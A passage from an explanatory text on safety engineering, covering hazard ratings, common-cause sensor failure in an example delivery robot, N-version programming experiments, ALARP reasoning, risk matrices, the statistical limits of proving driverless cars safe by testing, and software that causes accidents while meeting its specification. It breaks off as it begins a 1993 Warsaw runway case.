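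When the car in the earlier example brakes hard for no reason on a motorway with a lorry close behind, the crash could kill (S3) and the lorry driver can hardly avoid it (C3). Exposure is harder to rate. A car may have a lorry close behind it on almost every trip, which suggests E4, but only for a few per cent of its driving time, which suggests E3. E4 leads to ASIL D and E3 to ASIL C. Krisper, who works on car safety at Graz University of Technology, writes that going from D to C halves the development effort, so a carmaker has a strong financial reason to choose the lower rating. He also finds the wording of the scale vague. E2 covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and E3 covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where something that happens every other month belongs.

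A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to brake or steer out of trouble, so the controllability scale is unlikely to lower its safety requirements much. Its makers can still split a demanding requirement between two subsystems with lower ratings. Carmakers often do this because a single component can rarely meet the strictest requirements. The two subsystems must be independent of each other, which is hard to achieve.

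### Which mitigations come first

The Department of Defense lists five kinds of mitigation in order of decreasing effectiveness. For H1 they could look like this:

1. **Eliminate the hazard.** The company delivers only to customers whom the robot can reach without crossing a road.
2. **Alter the design to reduce the risk.** The route planner avoids wide and busy roads.
3. **Add a protective feature.** A second sensor holds the robot at the kerb when a vehicle is coming.
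4. **Add a warning.** The robot flashes a light at approaching drivers.
5. **Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.** Operators learn to watch crossings more closely.

Measures lower on this list depend on more things going right at the moment of danger. If a robot never uses a crossing, no vehicle can hit it there, however tired the operator is. A sensor has to work at that moment. A warning light has to work too, and a driver has to see it and brake in time. Training helps only if the operator is looking at the right one of several screens. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the department advises against relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone.

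### When rain blinds both sensors

The delivery company rejects the first option, since most of its customers live across a road. It chooses better routes, which remove 90% of the exposure, and a second sensor, which misses 1 approaching vehicle in 20. The 60 dangerous events a year fall to 6 with the new routes and to 0.3 with the sensor. One in 50 of those causes a serious injury:

1.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.006 a year

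This is well below the target of 0.01, but the calculation assumes that the second sensor works as well in these events as at any other time. The second sensor matters only when the first has missed a vehicle, and whatever caused that miss may affect both.

Suppose both sensors sit behind the same front panel, and in heavy rain a sheet of water runs down it and blinds them. If this happens in a fifth of the events, the second sensor is useless in that fifth and misses 1 in 20 in the rest:

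1.2 × 0.1 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.0288, or about 0.029 a year

The company now misses its target by a factor of almost three. In the events that matter, the second sensor fails 24% of the time, which is too often even for SIL 1. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes several protections fail together.

Ordinary testing could easily miss it. Suppose heavy rain falls during only 2% of crossings. A team that tested the second sensor on randomly chosen crossings would find that it missed about 7% of vehicles (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.05). Using that figure, the team would estimate about 0.008 injuries a year and conclude that it had met the target. To get the right answer, the team has to measure how often the second sensor fails *when the first one has failed*.

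A better sensor of the same kind would not help enough, because even if it never missed a vehicle in dry weather, rain alone would still cause 0.024 injuries a year. The company has to either remove the shared cause, for example by mounting the sensors separately and shielding them from water, or keep the robots at the kerb in heavy rain. Keeping them at the kerb would prevent the rain injuries and leave 0.0048 injuries a year, but the waiting robots would have to stay clear of the ramps that wheelchair users need.

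Hardware engineers have long dealt with this problem. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults are independent if the redundant parts have separate housings and power supplies, are electrically isolated, and are adequately shielded from their surroundings. Each precaution removes one possible shared cause of failure. The equivalent precautions for two programs are much less clear.

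### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Running the same program on three computers gives no protection against a bug, because all three will make the same mistake. In *N-version programming*, separate teams therefore each write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

How much this helps depends almost entirely on whether the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate the effect for three programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If not, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

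Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to read radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Before the experiment began, every program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program had a different set of tests, because a shared set might have eliminated the faults that the programs had in common.

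Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values differed, or if the program caused an error such as taking the square root of a negative number. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the failures were independent.

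About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered only one of the two angles that show this. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, which earlier users had already debugged. The students largely agreed on which parts of the task were hardest, and people who work separately probably still make mistakes in the same difficult parts.

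The experiment used one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They concluded that N-version programming may improve reliability by less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

A recent repetition supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which write software from instructions. Forty-eight of the resulting programs, written in three programming languages by several companies' models, passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometry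 error. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the first average comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which any two good programs can outvote. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

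Engineers can also use a second program only to detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe how, when two programs disagree, the Airbus A310's flap and slat control system disconnects and railway signals around Gothenburg turn red. This method requires a safe state to fall back on, which the delivery robot doesn't have in the middle of a road. It also can't detect an error when both programs give the same wrong answer.

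### As low as reasonably practicable

Reaching a numerical target may not be enough, because British law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually say *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the two phrases as equivalent.

The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine's owner should have made the roof and sides of an underground road secure. The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same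 amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

An employer may therefore have to pay for a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE has no formula for how much more, but its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb. An employer may have to spend up to three times the value of the benefits for risks to workers, twice the value for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. The employer's finances don't count, so a struggling company is held to the same standard as a rich one.

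In most cases nobody does this calculation. Inspectors instead compare what the employer does with recognized good practice, which may already reflect such a judgement. HSE warns that something everyone in an industry does is not necessarily good practice. With a new technology there may be no good practice to follow, so the employer has to compare risk and sacrifice directly.

Suppose the delivery company operates in Britain and its robots already wait at the kerb in heavy rain, leaving 0.0048 serious injuries a year. A third sensor would cost £50 per robot per year, or £100,000 for the fleet. If preventing a serious injury is worth £500,000 (also an invented figure), removing all the remaining risk would be worth £2,400 a year. The sensor would cost more than 40 times as much, so the company could reasonably leave it out. For a fleet with no other protection and 1.2 serious injuries a year,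 a sensor at the same price could be worth up to £600,000 a year, and leaving it out would be hard to defend.

A measure can also create a new risk. HSE's example is a scaffold fan, a platform that catches objects before they fall on passers-by. Putting it up exposes the scaffolders to a risk of falling. The employer has to control that risk too, and should not install the fan if the scaffolders' risk, even when properly controlled, is greater than the risk it prevents. The delivery company would have to make the same comparison for robots that wait on a narrow pavement in the rain.

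### Objections to expected risk

The probabilities for the robot were invented, and a company with a new product may not have much better ones. Nobody has observed enough cases of a robot driving in front of a car to know how often someone gets hurt, so a figure such as "one in 50" may be little more than a guess. Multiplying such guesses gives a result that looks much more precise than it is.

HSE's answer is *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst varies the uncertain figures to see whether the conclusion changes. If the robots wait in the rain, the company meets its target as long as no more than one dangerous event in 24 causes a serious injury. The original guess was one in 50, so it could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the decision. If the robots don't wait, the company misses its target once rain blinds both sensors in more than about 3.5% of the events. The team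 should therefore measure the effect of rain before it refines anything else. Krisper goes further and recommends replacing single figures with ranges or probability distributions, so that the result shows the uncertainty.

This is a good answer for figures that are in the calculation, but if a team never thought of rain, its calculation has no rain figure to vary.

Risk matrices avoid some of the false precision but introduce other errors. Krisper repeats an example that earlier critics used against the matrix in an older edition of MIL-STD-882. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the second leak higher because each spill is worse. But the first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

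Matrices can also give very different risks the same rating. The 2012 matrix rates an improbable accident that kills a hundred people as medium, and gives the same rating to an equally improbable one that makes one person miss a day's work. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. When more severe hazards tend to be rarer, a matrix can be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than chance. Cox thinks this pattern may be common in practice, but accepts that matrices can be very useful when more severe hazards tend to be more likely (quoted by Wolters Kluwer).

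Some of the trouble with risk matrices comes from careless use. *Developing and Using Risk Matrices* (2005), a paper based mainly on experience in the defence industry, describes them as a simple way to sort risks, but one that people often develop and use incorrectly. Better design can also help readers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the second, each step on the scales stood for a fivefold increase. People who saw the steps labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 correctly answered an average of 7.6 out of 18 questions about comparing risks. With the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, the average rose to 10.4, a large improvement from a simple change, though people still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. The participants were not engineers, so professionals may do better.

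These are problems with the matrix, not with expected risk. In the fuel example, multiplying the amount by the frequency revealed the matrix's error. A team with usable figures should multiply them and keep the matrix for a first rough sorting.

Averages also obscure how many people a single accident could injure. Suppose one of the robot's hazards injures one person every 250 years on average, while another derails a train and injures 400 people once every 100,000 years. Both contribute 0.004 injuries a year. A company that looked only at this average would have no reason to remove one hazard before the other, but few people living beside the railway would consider them equal.

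The company can account for this in the calculation by giving large accidents extra weight in the severity scale. HSE believes that decisions should reflect the public's view that one accident that kills ten people is worse than ten accidents that kill one each. A team can also plot the probability of exceeding each level of loss, from one injury to several hundred, instead of reporting a single average. Krisper recommends such curves, and they would make the derailment immediately visible. The team would still have to decide how much extra weight to give a disaster, and whatever the weight, whoever decides on release has to consider more than the total risk.

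HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for events that are unlikely but have severe consequences. If the true rate of the derailment were once in 10,000 years, it would contribute 0.04 injuries a year, four times the company's entire target. Ten years of running the fleet without a derailment would give almost no evidence that the estimate was wrong.

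## Why does a clean test record prove so little?

Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A test tries one input or one stretch of road, and the next one may be the first to trigger a fault. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, made the same point using cockroaches, calling it delusional to expect that the one you squash is the last in the kitchen.

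A few programs are so small that a computer can try every possible input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives the example of a program that takes three numbers from 0 to 255 and three yes-or-no settings. These inputs can combine in about 134 million ways, and Ashmore calculated that a modest 32-core computer could test all of them within a day. Nobody can do this for a car, because conditions on the street are never exactly the same twice. Its testers have to judge the situations they haven't tried from the ones they have, and statistics sets a limit on what they can conclude.

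### The rule of three

Suppose that a driverless car has the same small probability F of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability of getting through one mile safely is R = 1 − F, and the probability of getting through n miles safely is Rⁿ. If a car with this fatality rate would have only a 5% chance of such a long clean record, then the record is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The *confidence* is what remains of 100%:

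C = 1 − Rⁿ

Solving for the number of miles gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and for a small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. The formula then shrinks to the *rule of three*:

n ≈ 3/F

To show with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in a million miles, a car has to drive three million miles without it happening. For 99% confidence, it has to drive 4.6 million.

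In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, applied this formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

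That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Real cars will eventually kill someone, and the testers then have to estimate a death rate from the number of deaths. The estimate gets more precise as they count more deaths. To get within 20% of the true rate at 95% confidence, they need (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

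It is harder still to show that driverless cars are better than human drivers, unless they are very much better. If their true fatality rate is 20% lower, 5 billion miles would give them only an even chance of passing the statistical test. An 80% chance of passing takes 11 billion miles. If they are only 5% better, it takes 215 billion, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the corresponding distances are shorter:

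| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of passing) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

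A hundred cars could cover the 1.6 million miles in the last column in a month, but they would have to do it without a crash, and Google's test cars had already had 11 in about 1.3 million miles. The human rates are also uncertain, because many people do not report minor crashes. They also change over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car that matched the drivers of one decade could be worse than those of the next.

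The rule works for any rare event, including injuries from the delivery robot. The company's target is at most 0.01 serious injuries a year across its fleet of 2,000 robots, so it would need 3/0.01 = 300 years without one to show that the fleet meets the target. A single year with no serious injuries is hardly any evidence of that. With no protection, the fleet would cause an average of 1.2 serious injuries a year, 120 times the target, but it would still have a 30% chance (e^−1.2) of getting through its first year without one.

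Even after ten clean years, an inspector with no other evidence could not tell whether a fleet met the target. A fleet that exactly met it would have about a 90% chance of such a record. The fleet whose two sensors fail together in heavy rain, which misses the target by a factor of almost three, would still have a 75% chance.

### What 1,000 clean hours predict

A 95% confidence level means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a good record, not that the tested system has a 95% probability of being good enough. To get that probability, the analyst has to use Bayes' theorem to combine the test result with what they believed beforehand (the *prior*).

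Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure. They assumed that it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so its chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). For someone who knows nothing about the program, they treated every value of λ as equally likely before the test. A program with a high failure rate would probably have failed during the test, so the clean hours make high values less believable. The updated distribution is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over it gives a very simple result:

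P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t + t₀)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, its chance of running another 1,000 without failing is 1,000/2,000, or 50%. It has a 99% chance of getting through the next ten hours but only a 10% chance of getting through the next 9,000.

This is a serious problem for aircraft, whose critical systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. By their formula, a system needs a billion failure-free hours of testing to have a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure.

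They admit that complete ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers always know something about how a program was developed. So they also considered an engineer who has seen a program run for only 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the engineer must have believed before the test that the chance was 46%. The test raises it by only four percentage points.

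In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once every ten billion hours on average. These systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten of them. With ten running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114,155 years to appear. Ten thousand units would reduce the average to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

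Not everyone accepts that software has a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that a program which fails on a certain input will always fail on it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts this but argues that the time of the next failure is still uncertain, because nobody knows when that input will next turn up. Littlewood's argument is more convincing, at least for a program that takes its inputs from the outside world. The disagreement makes little difference to the value of a clean record, though, because Daniels and Tudor think people claim too much for the statistical methods.

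### Testing until nothing more goes wrong

When a program fails during testing, most teams fix the bug and keep testing, and failures eventually become rare. Koopman complained that people then call the program safe. The fixes usually do improve it, but the question is how fast.

Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running time, they estimated that it would run for an average of 289 seconds before the next failure. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds. Almost 12 times as much running time had made the expected time to the next failure less than four times as long. Littlewood later wrote that every set of failure data his research centre had analysed showed similar diminishing returns.

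Bugs differ enormously in how often they make a program fail. A bug that causes a failure every few minutes will almost certainly be found and fixed early, and fixing it helps a lot. The remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find, and fixing one helps less. In data from 1984 on nine large IBM software products, about a third of the bugs would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running.

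Bugs like that can add up, even if a single one may not seem worth worrying about. If a program contains 100 of them and runs day and night on 1,000 machines, together they will cause about 20 failures a year, most of a kind that nobody has seen before.

Some engineers hoped to avoid the long waiting times by measuring how quickly a program improves and extending the trend, which is called *reliability growth modelling*. Butler and Finelli tried it on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, each repair cut the failure rate by about three-quarters, a very good rate of progress. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for an aircraft after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. The figures for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

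A repair can also make a program worse. Most reliability growth models assume that every repair works, or average out the bad ones. Littlewood objects that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that earlier test results contain no information about the latest repair. He recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the hours without failure since the repair.

Two programs with no known bugs can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had all ten bugs fixed. The first will probably run for a long time before it fails. The second has been failing about once every thousand hours and most likely has more bugs.

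### When the software or the surroundings change

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same and that the future will resemble the test. Neither is likely for a driverless car. In the same mailing-list discussion as Chambers, Koopman (2025) warned that each software update, perhaps weekly, and each change in the surroundings "potentially invalidates previous experience".

Chambers went further and wrote that changing one line of code, or one parameter in a neural network, invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. This is too strict as a general rule. If a company changes the colour of the robot's status light, and the light's software runs on a separate computer, the earlier record of crossings is still some evidence of safety. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. Keeping it is hard to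 justify for a neural network, because there is often no way to tell which behaviours a changed parameter will affect.

A program can also fail without any change, because it reaches a state it was never in during the test. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that counts how often it has run and gives a wrong result when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. Testers could run it 65,535 times without seeing a failure, and the next run would fail. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020.

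For the same reason, running a million copies for an hour each is not as good as running one copy for a million hours, although the rule of three gives the same result for both. A million one-hour runs would never reach a fault that appears only on the second day. The miles of a test drive may not be independent either, for example when one snowstorm affects a hundred miles in a row. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses driverless cars without assuming independence, and finds that failures in consecutive miles require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

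How a company records failures also matters. A monitor that decides when a car should brake can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should, and a log that lists both as "failure" doesn't distinguish between them. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that analysts using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they believe they are being cautious.

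The calculations are useful even if their assumptions are normally wrong, as Strigini (2025) argued in the mailing-list discussion. Assuming that nothing changes favours the developer most, because every mile then counts in full. If a company's mileage is too small to support its claim even under that assumption, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

### Why not use a bigger fleet?

Kalra and Paddock's choice of a hundred cars now looks strange. Jones (2025), who writes the blog Shape of Code, called the 400-year figure "just silly". He imagined 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year. At 25 miles an hour, they would cover the 275 million miles in about five months and the 8.8 billion in 14 years.

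The arithmetic is right, and it shows that people can measure these rates. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked a different question, whether test-driving can show that a car is safe enough *before* a company sells it in large numbers. A fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already a mass release. Aviation has the same difficulty. Regulators can see from past records that most large airliners have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type, they must judge whether it will be like the others or will kill many passengers before its makers find the fault.

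If Jones's cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have killed about 30 people by the time they had covered 275 million miles. That would be excellent evidence of the danger, but collecting it would have harmed the public. And if the cars received an update every week, the miles driven over 14 years would be spread across more than 700 versions of the software.

A compromise is to let the fleet grow along with the evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for aircraft. Flight tests before certification might total only about a thousand flights, while a successful type may make a hundred million or more over its lifetime. No regulator can get enough evidence for all those flights in advance, but at first it needs confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the next six months. If they fly without a failure,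 that record helps justify flying a larger fleet for the following six months, and so on. According to Salako and Muhammad, Bishop and colleagues have developed a similar scheme for driverless cars. It exposes far fewer people to risk if the car turns out to be dangerous, although the early passengers are no safer.

### Slow systems and modest targets

The enormous testing times come from combining a very strict target with a system that makes many decisions an hour. A system that acts rarely is much easier to test, because testers can run through years of its decisions in a short time. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours, if each test takes a tenth of a second:

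| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They consider the lower rows optimistic because slow systems usually need more time for each input, and someone or something also has to check whether every answer is right. The computer that flies an aircraft receives at least ten inputs a second, so the lower rows don't apply to it.

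Testing does help with emergency systems, such as the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which has to act only when something else has gone wrong. To show with 99% confidence that such a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 46,000 demands without a failure. According to Littlewood, engineers carried out a test of that size at Sizewell. They did so after the plant had its licence. The earlier tests had not been statistically representative of real demands, and the experts who weighed the evidence at the time were willing to accept a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 demands but not one in 10,000.

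Computers have since become much faster. For a failure rate of one in a million at 99% confidence, Ashmore's formula requires 4.61 million clean tests. His 32-core machine, running 320 tests a second on each core, could finish them in under eight minutes. For a rate of one failure in a million *hours* of continuous running, the formula requires 4.61 million hours, which he thinks stretches plausibility.

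The delivery company could use the same approach for part of its problem. If a safety function may fail at most once in 120 dangerous events, the rule of three requires about 360 clean trials, which a team with a closed road and a few remote-controlled cars could run in several weeks. The company could also count how often a robot gets into a vehicle's path. If that happens 50 times as often as a serious injury, the fleet would need six clean years instead of 300. But the ratio of 50 to 1 is a guess, and the test does not check it.

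In fast testing, the inputs still have to occur about as often as they will in use, so 360 trials in dry weather would be weak evidence for the safety of a robot that works in the rain. The computer that runs the tests also has to behave like the one in the machine. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their earlier paper and found that simulation now lets engineers run enough tests, but that the doubt has largely shifted to whether they can trust the test equipment and the program that marks the answers. They also rejected the idea, which some readers had taken from their work, that there is one fixed limit to what testing can show. The limit for a shutdown system with a few lines of code is very different from the limit for an air traffic control network.

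### Adding what engineers already know

Before a sensible company puts a car on the road, its engineers analyse the hazards, check the code and run simulations, and a fair calculation should take this work into account. Turning this knowledge into a prior is difficult. An engineer may be able to defend a statement like "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this figure", but not an exact probability for every possible rate. If the analyst fills the gaps with a convenient curve and the test produces no failures, the result may depend mostly on the curve.

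*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by using only the prior beliefs that the engineer can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Their imaginary company aims to build a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, and is 90% sure that it has succeeded. It wants to claim, with 95% probability, only that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

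In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% of doubt all falls on cars that are just barely worse than human drivers, because these are the hardest to expose by driving. The company begins with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and 95% probability means odds of 19 to 1. Each clean mile shifts the odds slightly, and after n miles they have grown by a factor of

e^((p − ε)n)

where p is the human fatality rate and ε is the rate the company aims for. The odds have to grow by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

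If the company is only 10% sure, it starts with odds of 1 to 9, which must grow by a factor of 171. This takes 476 million miles. Once people have died, the method also requires far more driving than the classical calculation. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion to support the same claim. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the company's original goal, because its prior knowledge contains nothing about lower rates.

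The same method can estimate how much of the earlier evidence still counts after a change. Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, then moves to another or receives new software. If the engineers are certain that the change has not made the car more dangerous, they need no further miles. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more. If they are 80% sure, they need about 170 million more. That is more than they needed in the first city, because there they started with 90% confidence that the car was extremely safe, and now they have only 80% confidence that it is no more dangerous than before.

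A clean test record can lose much of its value as evidence when conditions change, even if they change for the better. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses an invented example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand clean winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 clean summer ones.

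Conservative Bayesian inference improves on counting miles alone, but most of the reduction in required miles comes from the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a company could justify such a figure with a simple backup system that stops the car safely. If the backup does not use machine learning, engineers can check it with established methods. Simulations and the record of similar systems can also help justify the figure.

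A development method's good record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the company would need eight earlier cars that were each a hundred times safer than a human driver. By the rule of three, showing that each car was that safe would have taken more than 27 billion miles without a death. Strigini concludes that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence one could justify before it.

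### What testing is good for

Testing is much better at showing that a system is dangerous than that it is safe. The company would need 300 clean years to support its injury target, but a few weeks of careful observation would be enough to reject the fleet without protection, which would put a robot in front of a vehicle about once every six days. Repairing the frequent bugs also helps a great deal, so IEEE Spectrum can reasonably call testing the key to reducing coding errors.

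A test is most useful when somebody already suspects a particular problem. Randomly chosen crossings would seldom reveal that heavy rain blinds both of the robot's sensors. A team that suspects the shared front panel can spray it with a hose and will see both sensors go blind at the first attempt. The result can't be counted in the rule of three, because the test doesn't resemble an ordinary day's crossings. It can reveal in an afternoon a problem that would otherwise take years to appear, but only if hazard analysis or luck has led someone to consider rain.

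The tester also has to know what counts as a failure. Someone who cut the delivery robot's connection in the middle of a road would have seen it stop within two seconds, as the rule required, and recorded a pass, even though stopping there is dangerous.

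## How can software that meets its specification cause an accident?

The delivery robot that stops in the middle of a road is following its specification. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argued that software usually contributes to accidents by doing what its specification requires. She traced nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes.

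Correctness and reliability describe how well a system meets its specification. Safety depends on whether the system harms people or property, which also depends on the rest of the machine, the people who use it, and where they use it. Software only sends signals. Whether a signal hurts anyone depends on what equipment receives it and who is nearby, so nobody can establish that a program is safe by examining the program alone. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. Even when the whole system is reliable, it can be unsafe. A chemical plant can make its product for years without a breakdown while it leaks poison into the neighbourhood.

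Leveson's *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* describes a mild example from Washington State, where many people travel by car ferry. A local car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. On a street, that is a reasonable sign of theft, because the car may be on the back of a tow truck. But customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as specified and disabled the cars, so nobody could drive them off at the other end.

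### Three routes to an unsafe program

Leveson describes three ways in which software can be correct and highly reliable but still unsafe.

The specified behaviour may itself be unsafe. In a planned test during a US Navy flight, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed, but nobody involved in the test knew this. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

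The specification may also leave out something that safety requires. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Leveson describes a test pilot who commanded his F-16 to raise its landing gear while it was standing on the runway. The computer raised the gear and damaged the aircraft, because nobody had required the software to check for weight on the wheels first. At a British chemical reactor that had an accident, nobody had told the software engineers that the water valve had to open before the catalyst valve, and they apparently assumed the order didn't matter.

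Finally, software can do everything in the specification and something else as well. Specifications mostly list required behaviour, and nobody can list everything a program must not do. Suppose the delivery robot's programmers add a start-up routine that briefly turns each wheel to check the motor. This breaks no requirement, but if someone restarts the robot at the edge of a kerb, it may roll into the road.

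These routes often overlap in real accidents, as the following four show.

### Warsaw, 1993: brakes that waited for both wheels

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. One of the pilots and a passenger died, and 51 people suffered serious injuries.

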